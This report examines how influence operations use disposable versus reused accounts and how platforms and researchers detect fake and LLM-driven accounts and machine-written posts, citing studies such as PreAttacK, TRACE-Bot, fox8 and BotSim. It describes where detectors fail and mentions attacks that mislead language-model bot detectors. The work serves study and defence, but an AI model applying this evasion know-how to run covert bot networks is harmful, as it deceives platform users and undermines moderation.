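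Some operators have clearly planned to use accounts only once. Secondary Infektion, an earlier Russian operation, posted at least 2,500 articles and other items on more than 300 platforms between 2014 and 2020. Its operators typically created an account, used it and abandoned it in less than an hour, according to *Exposing Secondary Infektion*, a report by Nimmo, Francois and colleagues for the research company Graphika. Suspensions could not have produced that pattern, because hundreds of platforms would have had to catch accounts within an hour for years.

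However, Graphika may have overestimated how consistently the operators used accounts only once. It identified the operation partly by its short-lived, single-use accounts, so it was less likely to find accounts that the operators had kept. Recorded Future, a security company, later identified at least two personas that the operators had reused, including a supposed French-speaking Armenian blogger.

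Doppelgänger also used disposable accounts. The ones that DFRLab saw attacking President Biden and Ukraine in the spring of 2024 had each posted one tweet, but they had been created between October and December 2023. The operators, or whoever supplied the accounts, had evidently kept a stock of them for months before using them. DFRLab's *The Russian influence operations targeting the 2024 US elections* (2024) reports that the campaign did something similar on Facebook, using an account to launch a single advertisement and then abandoning it.

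Other accounts go silent only temporarily. DFRLab's 2025 study followed 24 TikTok accounts that posted only fifteen videos between them from May to September 2024. Most would have looked abandoned in August, but they started again on 15 October and posted 229 videos in November. They also stopped completely from 29 December to 8 January, over the Russian New Year and Orthodox Christmas. On X, one group of accounts posting in German went quiet on 27 December 2024, while a related group of nine carried on. Those nine had posted in Turkish, Polish, Russian and Ukrainian until the autumn, when they all switched to German at about the same time.

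An account may also go silent because its whole campaign has paused. Nazari (2024), in *Illegal Russian Influence Operations Continue Despite Sanctions*, counted 959 Doppelgänger posts on X between 3 November and 4 December 2024, with hardly any between 10 and 23 November and more than 200 on the 24th. An account that posted once in early November and then stopped may have been disposable, or its operators may have stopped work for two weeks. A later post from the same account would settle which, but continued silence would not.

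### What single use costs

Accounts can be so cheap that an operator saves little by reusing them. Suppose an account costs 1.3 euro cents. For 1,000 posts, the operator spends €13 on accounts if each one posts once, and €1.30 if each one posts ten times. Reuse saves €11.70 in this case, and no amount of reuse could save more than €13.

Using each account once makes financial sense when the expected loss from reuse exceeds the €11.70 it saves per 1,000 posts. Ten posts on one account are visibly linked, so an investigator who finds one has found the other nine. The platform also gets ten chances to notice unusual behavior, which could lead it to the operator's websites, servers or better accounts. These can easily be worth more than €11.70, but their loss isn't certain, so the expected loss is their value multiplied by the extra risk from reuse. If they are worth €1,000, an extra risk of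 1.2% per 1,000 posts is enough to justify using each account once.

Paying for accounts that post only once can make an operation harder to trace, as Secondary Infektion shows. Most of its accounts published a single article, so Graphika's investigators found it hard to link one story to the next. Six years into the operation, they still could not say which organisation was behind it.

The price of accounts also explains why Doppelgänger discarded its content accounts but reused its amplification accounts. An original post with 1,000 amplifying replies needs one content account, which costs 1.3 cents. The accounts for the replies would cost €13 if each reply came from a new one, but only 26 cents if each account posted fifty replies, as in DFRLab's group of 39. For the 1.8 million posts that the German Foreign Office counted, a new account for every post would have cost €23,400, compared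 with €650 for 50,000 accounts.

Yet using accounts only once did little to protect Doppelgänger. Amplification accounts often shared posts from more than 30 content accounts in a day, so finding one of them could lead an investigator to all the others. The combination of many shares, few likes and hardly any followers was so unusual that researchers could find the posts without searching for political words. The Social Design Agency may have had priorities other than avoiding detection. According to Frühwirth and Smirnova, its leaked internal documents show that it set daily quotas for articles, memes and comments, and exaggerated the results to its clients in the Russian presidential administration. Nazari reports that for several months in 2024 the campaign posted links that did not lead to its own fake articles. A contractor that has to show volume may use up accounts because it has plenty.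 The campaign has kept its basic design, and DomainTools' *The SDA / Structura / Doppelgänger, Influence Operations, Infrastructure, Reach, and Potential*, published in May 2026, describes websites that supply material and groups of X bots that spread it.

The model also leaves out several things that can matter more than the 1.3-cent price of an account, including labour. If a person paid €6 an hour spends a minute setting up each account, that labour costs 10 cents, nearly eight times the price of the account. Secondary Infektion's operators worked by hand at least some of the time, so reusing accounts would have saved them much more than €11.70 per 1,000 posts.

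The model also assumes that an account will survive to make its tenth post. If the platform suspends half of the remaining accounts after each post, an operator hoping for ten posts per account will average only about two. Reuse then saves only about €6.50 per 1,000 posts, so operators have less reason to keep using an account. Quick suspension may therefore be part of the reason that so many of the accounts DFRLab studied in the winter of 2024–25 posted only once.

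The main thing disposable accounts lack is an audience. Secondary Infektion's operators started with no followers each time they opened a new account, and only one of their stories ever gained real attention in the countries they targeted. Operators who use disposable accounts have to reach readers some other way. Doppelgänger used amplification accounts and paid advertisements. On TikTok, which shows people videos from accounts they don't follow, disposable accounts could do well without either. DFRLab's *Massive Russian influence operation targeted former Ukrainian defense minister on TikTok* (2023) describes a network of more than 12,800 accounts that accused the minister, Oleksii Reznikov, of corruption. The accounts had stolen profile pictures and, with a handful of exceptions, posted one video each, according to the BBC's *Ukraine war*. One account's only video got 1.7 million views,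 probably helped by the real corruption scandal at Reznikov's ministry.

An older account with followers, by contrast, is worth keeping because it already has an audience, its age may make it look less suspicious, and it can't be replaced quickly. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2022) studied Twitter accounts that took part in selling retweets. Most of the accounts that Twitter later suspended dated from 2013 but did not become active until April 2015, and more than half had over 100 followers. The paper also examined 862 accounts that Twitter had not suspended. Vendors had probably hijacked many of these from real people, some of whom complained about it on the same accounts after getting them back.

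These 862 accounts posted about 1.2 million retweets, an average of 1,400 each, mostly between March and August 2017. Nearly all of them then stopped, with 379 active on 25 August and only 17 the next day. Elmas and colleagues suspect that Twitter had quietly restricted them, perhaps by demanding a phone number. Even if each account had cost €5, a retweet would have cost about 0.36 cents, roughly a quarter of the cost of one post from a 1.3-cent disposable account.

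## How platforms judge a single account

X suspended many Doppelgänger accounts soon after they began posting in the winter of 2024–25, so it must have had grounds to act against accounts that had done very little. A platform can judge an account by its registration data, its behavior since then, its profile and its connections. Much of the public evidence concerns Facebook, whose engineers have described their methods in research papers. According to MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook uses machine learning to detect fake accounts*, the company blocks some fake accounts before they are created and others before they become active, and has the most trouble with those already active.

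### Registration

A new account has no posts or friends, so the platform has to judge whoever is opening it. Fortune (2020) names the network address used to create an account as a standard feature for training a detector. According to Social Media Today, Reddit said in July 2026 that it looks "at signals right when an account is created" to stop suspicious users before they can post.

Stripe, a payments company that also sells fraud protection, advises businesses to record the email address, phone number, network address and device fingerprint at sign-up, in *How to detect fake users and multiaccount sign-up abuse*. A device fingerprint is a combination of settings, such as browser version and screen size, that often identifies one device. *Fake account creation*, another Stripe guide, also recommends checking whether the details of the claimed identity fit together. Social platforms probably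 collect much the same data, but this is an inference from what other online businesses do.

Sign-up details help separate operators from ordinary users mainly because operators need so many accounts. Someone opening 1,000 accounts must find 1,000 email addresses, and perhaps as many phone numbers and devices, or reuse them. Most people open one or two accounts on a phone they already own. A shared network address alone is weak evidence, because everyone in a student hall may have the same one.

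A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that people should find easy and software should find hard. The time someone takes to solve it is another signal. A genuine user can solve the puzzle and carry on, so a platform can require one on much weaker evidence than it would need to suspend the account. But a CAPTCHA does not stop a person from opening fake accounts by hand.

Outsiders can see almost none of this. But a profile may show when the account was created, and Facebook lists the countries of some Pages' administrators, as it did for the supposed Argentine news outlet El Horizonte.

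*Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks* (Breuer, Tingley and colleagues, 2023) reports that Facebook disabled 6.1 billion fake accounts in one year, more than twice its number of active users, and caught the vast majority during registration. It also puts the fake share of Facebook's active accounts at 4–5%, a figure that had barely changed for several years. Three of the paper's four authors worked at Meta.

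### Early behaviour

Once an account is open, the platform can measure how it is used. Reddit's tools check how quickly an account tries to write or post, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*, which quotes TechCrunch. A program can submit a long comment a second after opening a thread, but a person would need a minute or more to type it. X has a stricter test, according to its head of product, Nikita Bier, who said "if a human is not tapping on the screen", X would probably suspend the account and all those associated with it, Social Media Today reported. X's app would presumably have to record touches to enforce this.

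How an account moves around a site is also a plausible signal. People tend to scroll, open a thread and read some of it before replying, whereas software can go straight to the post it has chosen. A platform's servers receive every page request, so they could log the difference, but how much weight any platform gives it is not public. Facebook has confirmed that it uses sequences of actions, and *TIES* (2020) describes a Facebook model that analyses an account's interactions over time and is used for detecting fake accounts, among other things.

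These signals work best against simple software. An agent that operates a real phone or browser also taps and scrolls, and a person who pastes in comments written by ChatGPT taps and scrolls naturally. Of these signals, an outside observer sees only the times of public posts. Two Six Technologies used those times to find daily quiet hours in covert accounts, but could not tell from them whether anyone had touched a screen.

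On Facebook, the most useful early behaviour may be the choice of whom to befriend. Breuer and colleagues built an algorithm, PreAttacK, that scores new accounts by their friend requests before anyone has accepted them. It relies on a finding that some users attract far more requests from fake accounts than from real ones, and others the reverse. If a new account sends a request to user *v*, the algorithm estimates how likely a fake account would be to choose *v*:

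P(*v* | fake) = (α + requests *v* has received from fake accounts) / (α × number of users + all requests sent by fake accounts)

The small constant α keeps the probability above zero for users who have never received a request. A matching formula gives the probability for real accounts, and the ratio of the two probabilities determines how far one request should shift the estimate.

For example, suppose a user receives 30 of every million requests that fake accounts send and 10 of every million that real accounts send. A request to that user triples the odds that the sender is fake. If 5% of new accounts are fake, the odds start at 1 to 19. Five such requests multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, raising them to 243 to 19, a probability of 93%. Requests to users who receive a larger share of real accounts' requests than of fake accounts' requests lower the odds. PreAttacK treats incoming requests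 similarly.

Sending many requests doesn't raise an account's score, because a higher score would penalise sociable newcomers. Requests between new accounts also don't count, since an operator could otherwise alter the scores by opening many accounts at once.

After a new account had sent and received 20 friend requests in total, PreAttacK reached an AUC of about 0.9. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake account gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Established methods that rely on the network of friendships scored below 0.6 on new users. Fake accounts that eventually befriended a real person had sent and received a median of 29 requests by then, so PreAttacK would usually have had time to flag them first, though not if they made a friend within their first few requests.

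*Friend or Faux* (2020), an earlier Facebook study of accounts that were less than seven days old or had sent fewer than 50 friend requests, found that many fake accounts, like many real ones, rarely or never have a request rejected. This limits how well rejections can identify fake accounts. Outsiders can't see rejected or pending requests.

### Profile and connections

The profile is the easiest part of an account for outsiders to study, and most academic detectors rely heavily on it. *BotDMM* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists the public details that its detector uses on Twitter, including the numbers of followers and accounts followed, username length, number of active days, and whether the account still has the default picture. Operators who create accounts in bulk often leave the picture or biography blank, and their accounts follow many people but have few followers.

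However, genuine newcomers can look much the same, and an operator can easily fill in a profile, as whoever ran the Clemson network did. Followers are harder to fake convincingly than a biography, though sellers offer them too.

In conference slides, Xu (2021) argues that attackers can manipulate an account's direct features, such as its location, number of posts and number of friends. Facebook's Deep Entity Classification system instead summarises the properties of the accounts around a user, such as the average age of the user's friends. An operator who can enter any age for an account has little control over the ages of a stranger's friends. MIT Technology Review reports that the system uses more than 20,000 such features per account. Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Entity Classification*, estimate that the system, which scores all users continuously, cut abusive accounts by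 27% beyond what other methods had already caught.

Outsiders can gather only part of this information. Follower lists are often public on X, but many Facebook users hide their friend lists, and Reddit lets users hide their posting history, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026). Facebook published the general design of Deep Entity Classification but not the trained model, so outsiders can't run it on an account to check a decision.

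Connections also take time to form. Facebook's classifiers reach an AUC above 0.98 on long-standing users, but they depend on friendships and shared content, which the company wants to keep fake accounts from having. Breuer and colleagues call this the "early detection paradox".

### From signals to a score

No single signal is enough to judge an account, so platforms train classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to weigh many signals together. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, April 2026) gives a complete design for an academic classifier that finds LLM-driven accounts using only data an outsider could collect.

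TRACE-Bot takes three kinds of input: the profile, the order of the account's actions, and its posts. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, converts the words in the profile into a list of numbers. A small neural network does the same for the numerical data, such as follower counts, measures of the action sequence, and scores from two programs that estimate whether a machine wrote the posts. The system joins the two lists and passes them through further layers, which produce one number for "human" (*h*) and one for "bot" (*b*). A standard formula, the softmax, turns those into a probability:

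P(bot) = e^*b* / (e^*h* + e^*b*)

If *h* is 0 and *b* is 3, the probability is about 95%. The researchers describe an account called "BTC Hope" that scored 99.5%. Its biography was full of trending cryptocurrency hashtags, and it followed far more accounts than followed it.

To act on a score, a platform has to set a threshold. With two categories, the usual choice is to flag any account above 50%. A 99% threshold would miss more bots but wrongly flag fewer people. A platform could also use several thresholds, such as asking for a CAPTCHA at 70% and suspending the account at 99%. Reddit seems to do something similar, since it requires only accounts that show something "fishy" to prove they are human, but it hasn't published its thresholds.

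TRACE-Bot's most unusual input is the sequence of an account's actions. It records each original post as O, each repost as R and each reply as P, then compresses the resulting string with zlib, a common program that replaces repeated stretches with short references to an earlier copy. An account that has posted 200 replies in a row becomes 200 copies of P, which shrink to about a dozen bytes. People usually mix replies, reposts and original posts less regularly, depending on what they come across, so their strings compress less. If the three letters came in a completely random order, any program would need at least about 40 bytes on average to store 200 of them.

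The paper defines the compression ratio as compressed size divided by original size, so repetitive accounts have lower ratios, not higher ones as stated in the text. The sequence records only the order of actions, not the time between them, so an account that replies every 43 minutes produces the same string as one that replies at irregular intervals.

Wang and colleagues report that the system correctly classified 98.46% of test accounts from one dataset, Fox8-23, and 97.50% from another, BotSim-24. The Fox8-23 test used 20% of the dataset's 2,280 accounts, and half of the test accounts were bots. The published rates correspond to 4 of 228 people wrongly flagged and 3 of 228 bots missed. For BotSim-24, they correspond to 9 of 200 people wrongly flagged and 1 of 200 bots missed.

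Most of that success came from the profile. Profile data alone matched the full system on Fox8-23 and outperformed it on BotSim-24, scoring 99.0%. Action sequences alone scored 88.2% on Fox8-23 but only 55.0% on BotSim-24, where guessing would score 50%. The compression test therefore contributed little to either result, at least against bots that mix their actions.

### Why a benchmark score does not carry over

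Both datasets differ from a live platform in ways that make the accounts easier to sort. The bots in Fox8-23 came from one Twitter network that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams. Researchers found the network because some accounts had posted text that revealed the use of AI, so the dataset covers only bots whose operators were careless in that way. The human accounts came from four older collections, three of which have names that date them to 2017, 2018 and 2019. TRACE-Bot's inputs included account creation dates, so the classifier may partly have learned which accounts came from an older collection. That would help to explain why profile data did so well, but the same cue would be useless on X.

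*BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced BotSim-24, a dataset designed to make detection harder. It combines 1,907 real accounts from six Reddit news forums with 1,000 simulated accounts run by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. (Wang and colleagues' summary of the dataset swaps the two totals.) The researchers instructed the simulated accounts to spread disinformation about subjects such as the war in Ukraine while also joining ordinary news discussions. They matched these accounts to real Reddit users in how often they posted, how many forums they used and how they divided their time between posts and comments.

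Older detectors did much worse on these accounts. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, had an accuracy of 97.0% on a Twitter dataset from 2015 but 75.7% on BotSim-24. That is only about 10 percentage points better than labelling every BotSim-24 account human, which would have scored about 66% because 1,907 of the 2,907 accounts were human. A method that looked only at the posts scored 50.8%, which is below that baseline.

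Methods that used the network of replies did best, scoring up to 89.9%, but they benefited from a flaw in the simulation. The real users had written their comments before the bots existed, so no person ever replied to a bot, and a classifier could learn to treat accounts without human replies as bots. When Qiao and colleagues tested this by reversing some links, performance fell at first as the artificial pattern weakened. On Reddit itself, people did reply to the University of Zurich's accounts and awarded them deltas.

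TRACE-Bot reached 99.0% on the profile data alone, while no classifier that used only Qiao and colleagues' numerical account data got above 77.5%. The most likely reason for the gap is that TRACE-Bot also used the wording of the profiles. A language model had written the simulated users' names and descriptions, and GPT-2 may have learned to recognize that model's style. If so, the advantage could disappear when a different model or a person writes the profiles.

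Bots also change over time, so a detector trained on old ones may fail on newer ones. In *Bots Don’t Sit Still*, Alzahrani, Beale and Hendley (2025) tracked ten behaviours in 2,615 promotional Twitter bots from 2009 to 2020. Early bots rarely replied, while those that first appeared after 2012 replied more, and video appeared at about the same time. Over the whole period, yearly totals rose for nine of the ten behaviours, including links, hashtags and duplicated text.

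The rising totals are weaker evidence than the changes in what bots did. The researchers collected at most the 3,200 most recent posts from each account, which favours later years, and the totals depend on how many of the bots were active each year. Twelve yearly figures are also too few for the study's statistical tests to distinguish a lasting trend from chance with much confidence. The data end in 2020, so they provide no direct evidence about LLM-driven accounts.

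*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, March 2026) divided each account's history into short segments and measured how much each segment differed from what came before. Genuine accounts usually changed by a moderate amount. Bots tended to change either very little, because they repeated a routine, or a great deal, possibly because an operator had given them a new purpose. An older food account that suddenly started posting about Kashmir, like those Ng and Carley describe, would fit the second pattern.

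A classifier that used only these changes had an F1 score of 0.86 (F1 combines precision and the share of bots caught, and 1 is perfect). Botometer-v4, a well-known detector with more than 1,000 features, scored 0.92 on the same Twitter accounts. However, the LLM-driven bots in Fox8-23 varied their actions about as much as people did, and only the content of their posts varied more. Ariyarathne and colleagues also tested a method that looks for accounts reposting the same things. It scored 0.99 on Fox8-23 but averaged only 0.53 across 32 influence campaigns, so a near-perfect score can depend heavily on the particular network of bots.

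### How rare bots make false positives common

Even a detector that kept its accuracy on a live platform could flag many genuine users, because bots make up a much larger share of the datasets than of most platforms. If 2% of 1,000,000 accounts are bots, a detector that catches 95% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people will flag 19,000 of the 20,000 bots and 9,800 of the 980,000 people. Its precision is 66%, so about one flagged account in three belongs to a genuine user.

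If only 0.2% of the accounts are bots, the same detector flags 1,900 bots and 9,980 people. Its precision falls to 16% because there are a tenth as many bots to find and slightly more people to flag by mistake. A higher threshold improves precision but misses more bots. The table compares this detector with a stricter setting that, for illustration, catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 0.1% of people.

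| Bots among 1,000,000 accounts | Detector setting | Bots flagged | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (2%) | Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 66% |
| 2,000 (0.2%) | Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,900 | 9,980 | 16% |
| 20,000 (2%) | Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 16,000 | 980 | 94% |
| 2,000 (0.2%) | Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,600 | 998 | 62% |

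Accuracy does not reveal the problem. When 2% of accounts are bots, the first detector classifies 98.9% correctly, but a detector that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly. When 0.2% are bots, flagging nobody is 99.8% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the first detector.

TRACE-Bot would do worse than the detector in the example. On Fox8-23, it wrongly flagged 4 of 228 people, or about 1.8%. At that rate, and with 2% of accounts being bots, its precision would be about 53%. On BotSim-24, it wrongly flagged 9 of 200 people, which would lower its precision to about 31%. These counts are too small to estimate either rate closely, and the true rate for Fox8-23 could easily be 0.5% or 4%. A platform with hundreds of millions of users would need a far larger test before it suspended anyone based on such a score.

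By the same arithmetic, checks are more precise at registration. If Facebook disabled 6.1 billion accounts in a year, mostly during registration, fake attempts must have greatly outnumbered real ones. Suppose 80% of 1,000,000 attempts are fake. The detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real people then blocks 760,000 fakes and 2,000 people, a precision of 99.7%. The fakes that remain are rarer and resemble genuine accounts more closely, so they are harder to identify in later checks.

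### An account with one post

Most of these methods provide little information about an account that has posted once. If it has sent and received no friend requests, PreAttacK's estimate stays at its starting value, 5% in the example above. TRACE-Bot's action sequence is a single letter, which becomes longer when zlib compresses it. Ariyarathne and colleagues' bot detector covered only accounts with at least 20 posts and at least three segments to compare. If the account has no friends, Facebook has no friends' ages to average.

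The platform still has the profile, the text of the post, some record of how it was submitted, and the registration data. But Breuer and colleagues point out that an account that has just passed the registration checks will also pass similar classifiers until something about it changes. Stripe advises businesses that confirm one abusive account to search their records for others that share its details, so a phone number or device recorded at registration may later count against an account that looked harmless when it opened. A platform could therefore suspend an account weeks after its only post, and an outsider would see nothing that explained the timing.

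The base rate also determines how strong the remaining evidence must be. If 2% of accounts are bots, the odds that any one of them is a bot are 1 to 49. To be 95% sure, a platform needs odds of 19 to 1, so its evidence must be about 930 times as common among bots as among people. A blank profile picture or a fast reply is far weaker evidence than that. A phone number shared with hundreds of suspended accounts might be strong enough, and so might a post that contains part of the model's instructions, as some of the Clemson network's posts did.

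## What the text of a post can show

Some accounts in the Clemson network gave themselves away by posting parts of their instructions. A similar mistake exposed fox8, the Twitter network behind the Fox8-23 dataset. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched for the phrase "as an ai language model", which ChatGPT tended to use when refusing a request. They found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts, posted from October 2022 to April 2023.

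Most of those accounts were probably genuine. Yang and Menczer checked 100 by hand and judged that 76 likely belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had written. They noticed that some of the rest kept linking to the same three websites, which looked like news outlets but hid their owners. They then collected every account that linked to any of the three and found 1,140, which followed one another and posted other people's selfies.

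Roughly 1% of the network's recent tweets (1,205) revealed that a language model had written them. About 81% of these were refusals to write something harmful, and another 12% were statements that the model couldn't do something, such as browse Twitter. A more careful operator would have deleted them before anyone saw them, and a model that refuses fewer requests, like the one the Clemson network switched to, would produce fewer of them.

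### How detectors work

The other 99% of fox8's posts contain no such giveaway, so a researcher or platform needs a machine-text detector to judge them. Most detectors either measure how predictable the words are or learn from labelled examples.

Predictability is a clue because of how language models write. At each step, a model gives every possible next word a probability and usually picks a likely one. A detector can run a model over an existing post and look up the probability *p* of each word that actually appears. The surprise of a word, measured in bits, is −log₂ *p*, and a standard summary of the whole text is its perplexity:

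perplexity = 2^(average surprise per word)

If a language model assigns the words of a four-word text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2, their surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits. The average is 1.75 bits, so the perplexity is 2^1.75, or about 3.4. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among about 3.4 equally likely words each time. A low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text.

However, an unusual subject makes text less predictable, whoever wrote it. The detector Binoculars corrects for this by using two models. It compares the text's perplexity with the perplexity one model assigns to the other's predictions at the same points.

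A classifier trained on texts labelled "human" or "machine" can learn any difference between the two sets, including ones unrelated to authorship, such as length or the number of hashtags.

### Why a short post gives little evidence

Suppose that words written by people are on average 0.5 bits more surprising than words written by a model, and that the surprise of individual words has a standard deviation of 3 bits. If the words vary independently, the average over *n* words has a standard deviation of 3/√*n*. For a 20-word post this is 0.67 bits, which is larger than the 0.5-bit gap between people and the model. A detector using this average would have an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. For 400 words the standard deviation falls to 0.15 bits, and the AUC rises to 0.99.

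Editing weakens the evidence further. If a person has rewritten half the words in the 20-word post, the gap halves and the AUC drops to 0.60. Twenty posts of that length from one account add up to 400 words, so an account's history can be revealing even when no single post is, but a disposable account that posts once has no history to examine.

Yang and Menczer tried a classifier that OpenAI offered in 2023, which scored text from 0 to 100. They averaged the scores of each account's tweets and chose the cutoff that best separated the fox8 accounts from 1,140 human ones, with an F1 score of 0.84. When they applied this method to 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, it labelled 815 as bots. They inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had only one or two very short tweets, and "thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60. OpenAI later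 withdrew the classifier.

If someone writes a post in Turkish and a model translates it into English, the model chooses the words but the person supplies the content. A detector that flags the translation has correctly identified model-written text, but a moderator who removes the post removes a person's opinion.

### Detectors trained on social media posts

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues tried to train detectors on more realistic examples. They collected 73,521 messages that people had written on Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages. Two language models then wrote replies at the same points in the same discussions, imitating the original users and roughly matching the length of their messages. Each model did this with and without the users' earlier conversations as a guide, which produced 263,594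 pairs of human and machine messages.

Both texts in a pair respond to the same discussion, so a classifier can't succeed just by learning that machines and people write about different subjects. Trokhymovych and colleagues compared their detectors with Binoculars and with two classifiers trained on other datasets, OSM-Det and one trained on MultiSocial. The table gives the AUC of each.

| Detector | Single messages, paired data | Single messages, fox8 | Whole accounts, fox8 |
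|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| OSM-Det | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Trained on MultiSocial | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Trained on the paired data (mBERT version) | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

OSM-Det scored 0.999 and the MultiSocial classifier 0.974 on the kind of data each was trained on. Both were only slightly better than chance at judging single messages from fox8, which neither had seen. The detector trained on pairs did better but still fell from 0.96 to 0.72. Part of that drop may come from errors in the labels, since Yang and Menczer couldn't be sure that ChatGPT had written everything the fox8 accounts posted.

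The detector did much better on whole accounts than on single messages because it averaged its scores over many messages. With 20 messages per account, its AUC on fox8 was already about 0.97. Longer single messages were also easier to classify. One version of the detector scored 0.92 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 on those above 150, while Binoculars scored 0.62 and 0.78.

Fox8 is an easy test, as Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge, because its bots date from 2023 and had exposed themselves. In their data, messages from the larger of the two models were harder to detect, so the detectors would probably do worse against accounts that use a strong model from 2026.

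Detectors did worse in other recent tests of short posts. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) contains 12,000 short texts built from 3,000 real posts about disasters. Each original has a version that a model only proofread, a new post that a model wrote from the same facts, and a more emotional rewrite of that new post. Zhou and Zhan tested Binoculars, another predictability measure called Fast-DetectGPT, and several language models that they asked who had written each post. The AUCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.52. At a threshold meant to flag few human posts, the best method caught 3.6% of the machine-written ones.

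Training OSM-Det further on disaster posts raised its AUC to 0.82. But a classifier that used only seven surface features, such as hashtags, links, punctuation and length, scored 0.78 at telling the original posts from the new factual ones. OSM-Det scored 0.73 on the same task, and 0.59 after Zhou and Zhan evened out the surface differences. Much of what OSM-Det had learned was therefore about formatting, which an operator or a different model could change even if no one was trying to avoid detection.

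The results also depend on whether the detector was trained on text from the operator's model. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, generated tweets on 11 controversial subjects, including abortion and Brexit. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right 94.5% of the time when GPT-4o had written the machine tweets in its ordinary style, but only half the time when they came from a version of GPT-4o adapted to the style of real tweets. A classifier trained on that version's output reached 72%, but an outsider would rarely have such examples. A platform might have them if it had already identified some of the operator's accounts in another way.

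### How generated networks differ from real ones

A large set of posts may have unusual averages even if single posts are hard to classify. In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng and Carley (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to create 45,745 accounts, which posted 77,037 tweets about a dispute over an invented song contest. They compared these with statistics from about 200 million real X users, both people and bots.

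The generated tweets contained about 1.4 first-person pronouns each, compared with 0.7 for real bots and people, and nearly four times as many hashtags. They had no swear words and almost no abusive terms, which Ng and Carley attribute to the model's safeguards. They averaged 0.003 positive words each, compared with about 3 in real posts. Such a low figure is hard to believe for a singer's fans, so the measurement may be wrong.

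Many of these differences come from the instructions and the choice of model. When Ng and Carley gave more detailed instructions, most of the measures moved closer to those of real accounts, although positive words reached only about 0.5 per post. The accounts also formed star-shaped clusters like those around real bots, but Ng and Carley had instructed them to interact mainly with accounts that shared their views. A platform could use such averages to find one carelessly run network, but could not expect the next network to have the same averages.

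### Language models as detectors

A language model can also classify an account as a likely bot from its profile and posts. This looked promising in 2024. A University of Washington team rewrote bots' posts to seem more genuine and made other changes, which together reduced the performance of existing detectors by up to 30%. The team's own detectors, language models trained for the task, lost only 2.3%.

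Orenstein and Birman (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, tested language models as bot detectors on 2,000 Twitter accounts, half of them bots. When they altered what the models read about the bots, accuracy fell by up to 48%. The text this kind of detector reads comes from the account's owner, who therefore has some influence over the verdict.

Orenstein and Birman's main defence was to combine several different models, so that an alteration that misled one would be less likely to mislead all of them. The combination kept about 86% accuracy under attack and wrongly flagged about 13% of genuine accounts. If 2% of a platform's accounts were bots, more than six in seven flagged accounts would belong to real people, even if the combination caught every bot.

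### Whether readers can tell

People do little better than the weaker detectors. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 214 LinkedIn users. Each saw one post that a person had written before 2020 and three older posts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemma 3 had reworked. The participants recognised 67% of the human posts and 43% of the altered ones. Overall they were right 49% of the time, with "don't know" counted as wrong.

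The participants tended to assume that a person had written a post. They called 22% of the human posts AI-altered, and about twice that share of the posts that really were. If 2% of the posts on a site were AI-altered, one reader's suspicion would raise the probability that a given post was AI-altered to about 4%.

This test was hard because the altered posts kept a person's content. Dawkins and colleagues tested 250 people on tweets that a model had written itself. Participants were right 61% of the time for ordinary GPT-4o and 54% for the adapted version. In a political discussion described in the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, participants struggled to identify AI accounts with invented personas, and the choice of language model made little difference.

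Experience with language models may help readers recognize machine-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which people who used language models every day for writing identified machine-written non-fiction with high accuracy, though such texts are much longer than a typical post. Conversing with an account may also help. In one study covered by the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), women who knew in advance that they might be talking to a chatbot were right about 85% of the time. Many of the accounts in earlier sections never answered a reply, so readers could not question them.

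### Whom detectors wrongly flag

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays by second-language writers for TOEFL, an English exam. The detectors wrongly labelled more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The TOEFL essays that every detector got wrong had especially low perplexity, probably because their writers used a smaller range of words. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich their vocabulary.

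Later work suggests that the rate of false positives varies greatly between detectors. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by second-language writers. Of the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, which were almost certainly human, Binoculars flagged 0.0%, Fast-DetectGPT 25% and a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa 93%. Four older predictability measures flagged nearly all of them. A low rate does not prove that a detector works, since it may flag very little of anything, and Binoculars did poorly on the fox8 tweets.

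Park and colleagues also tested versions of the same manuscripts that native speakers had edited by hand. After editing, the share flagged fell from 17% to 8% with one classifier, MAGE, but rose from 25% to 32% with Fast-DetectGPT. Better English could help or harm the same writer, depending on the detector. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers, so it cannot show how much worse second-language writers fare than others.

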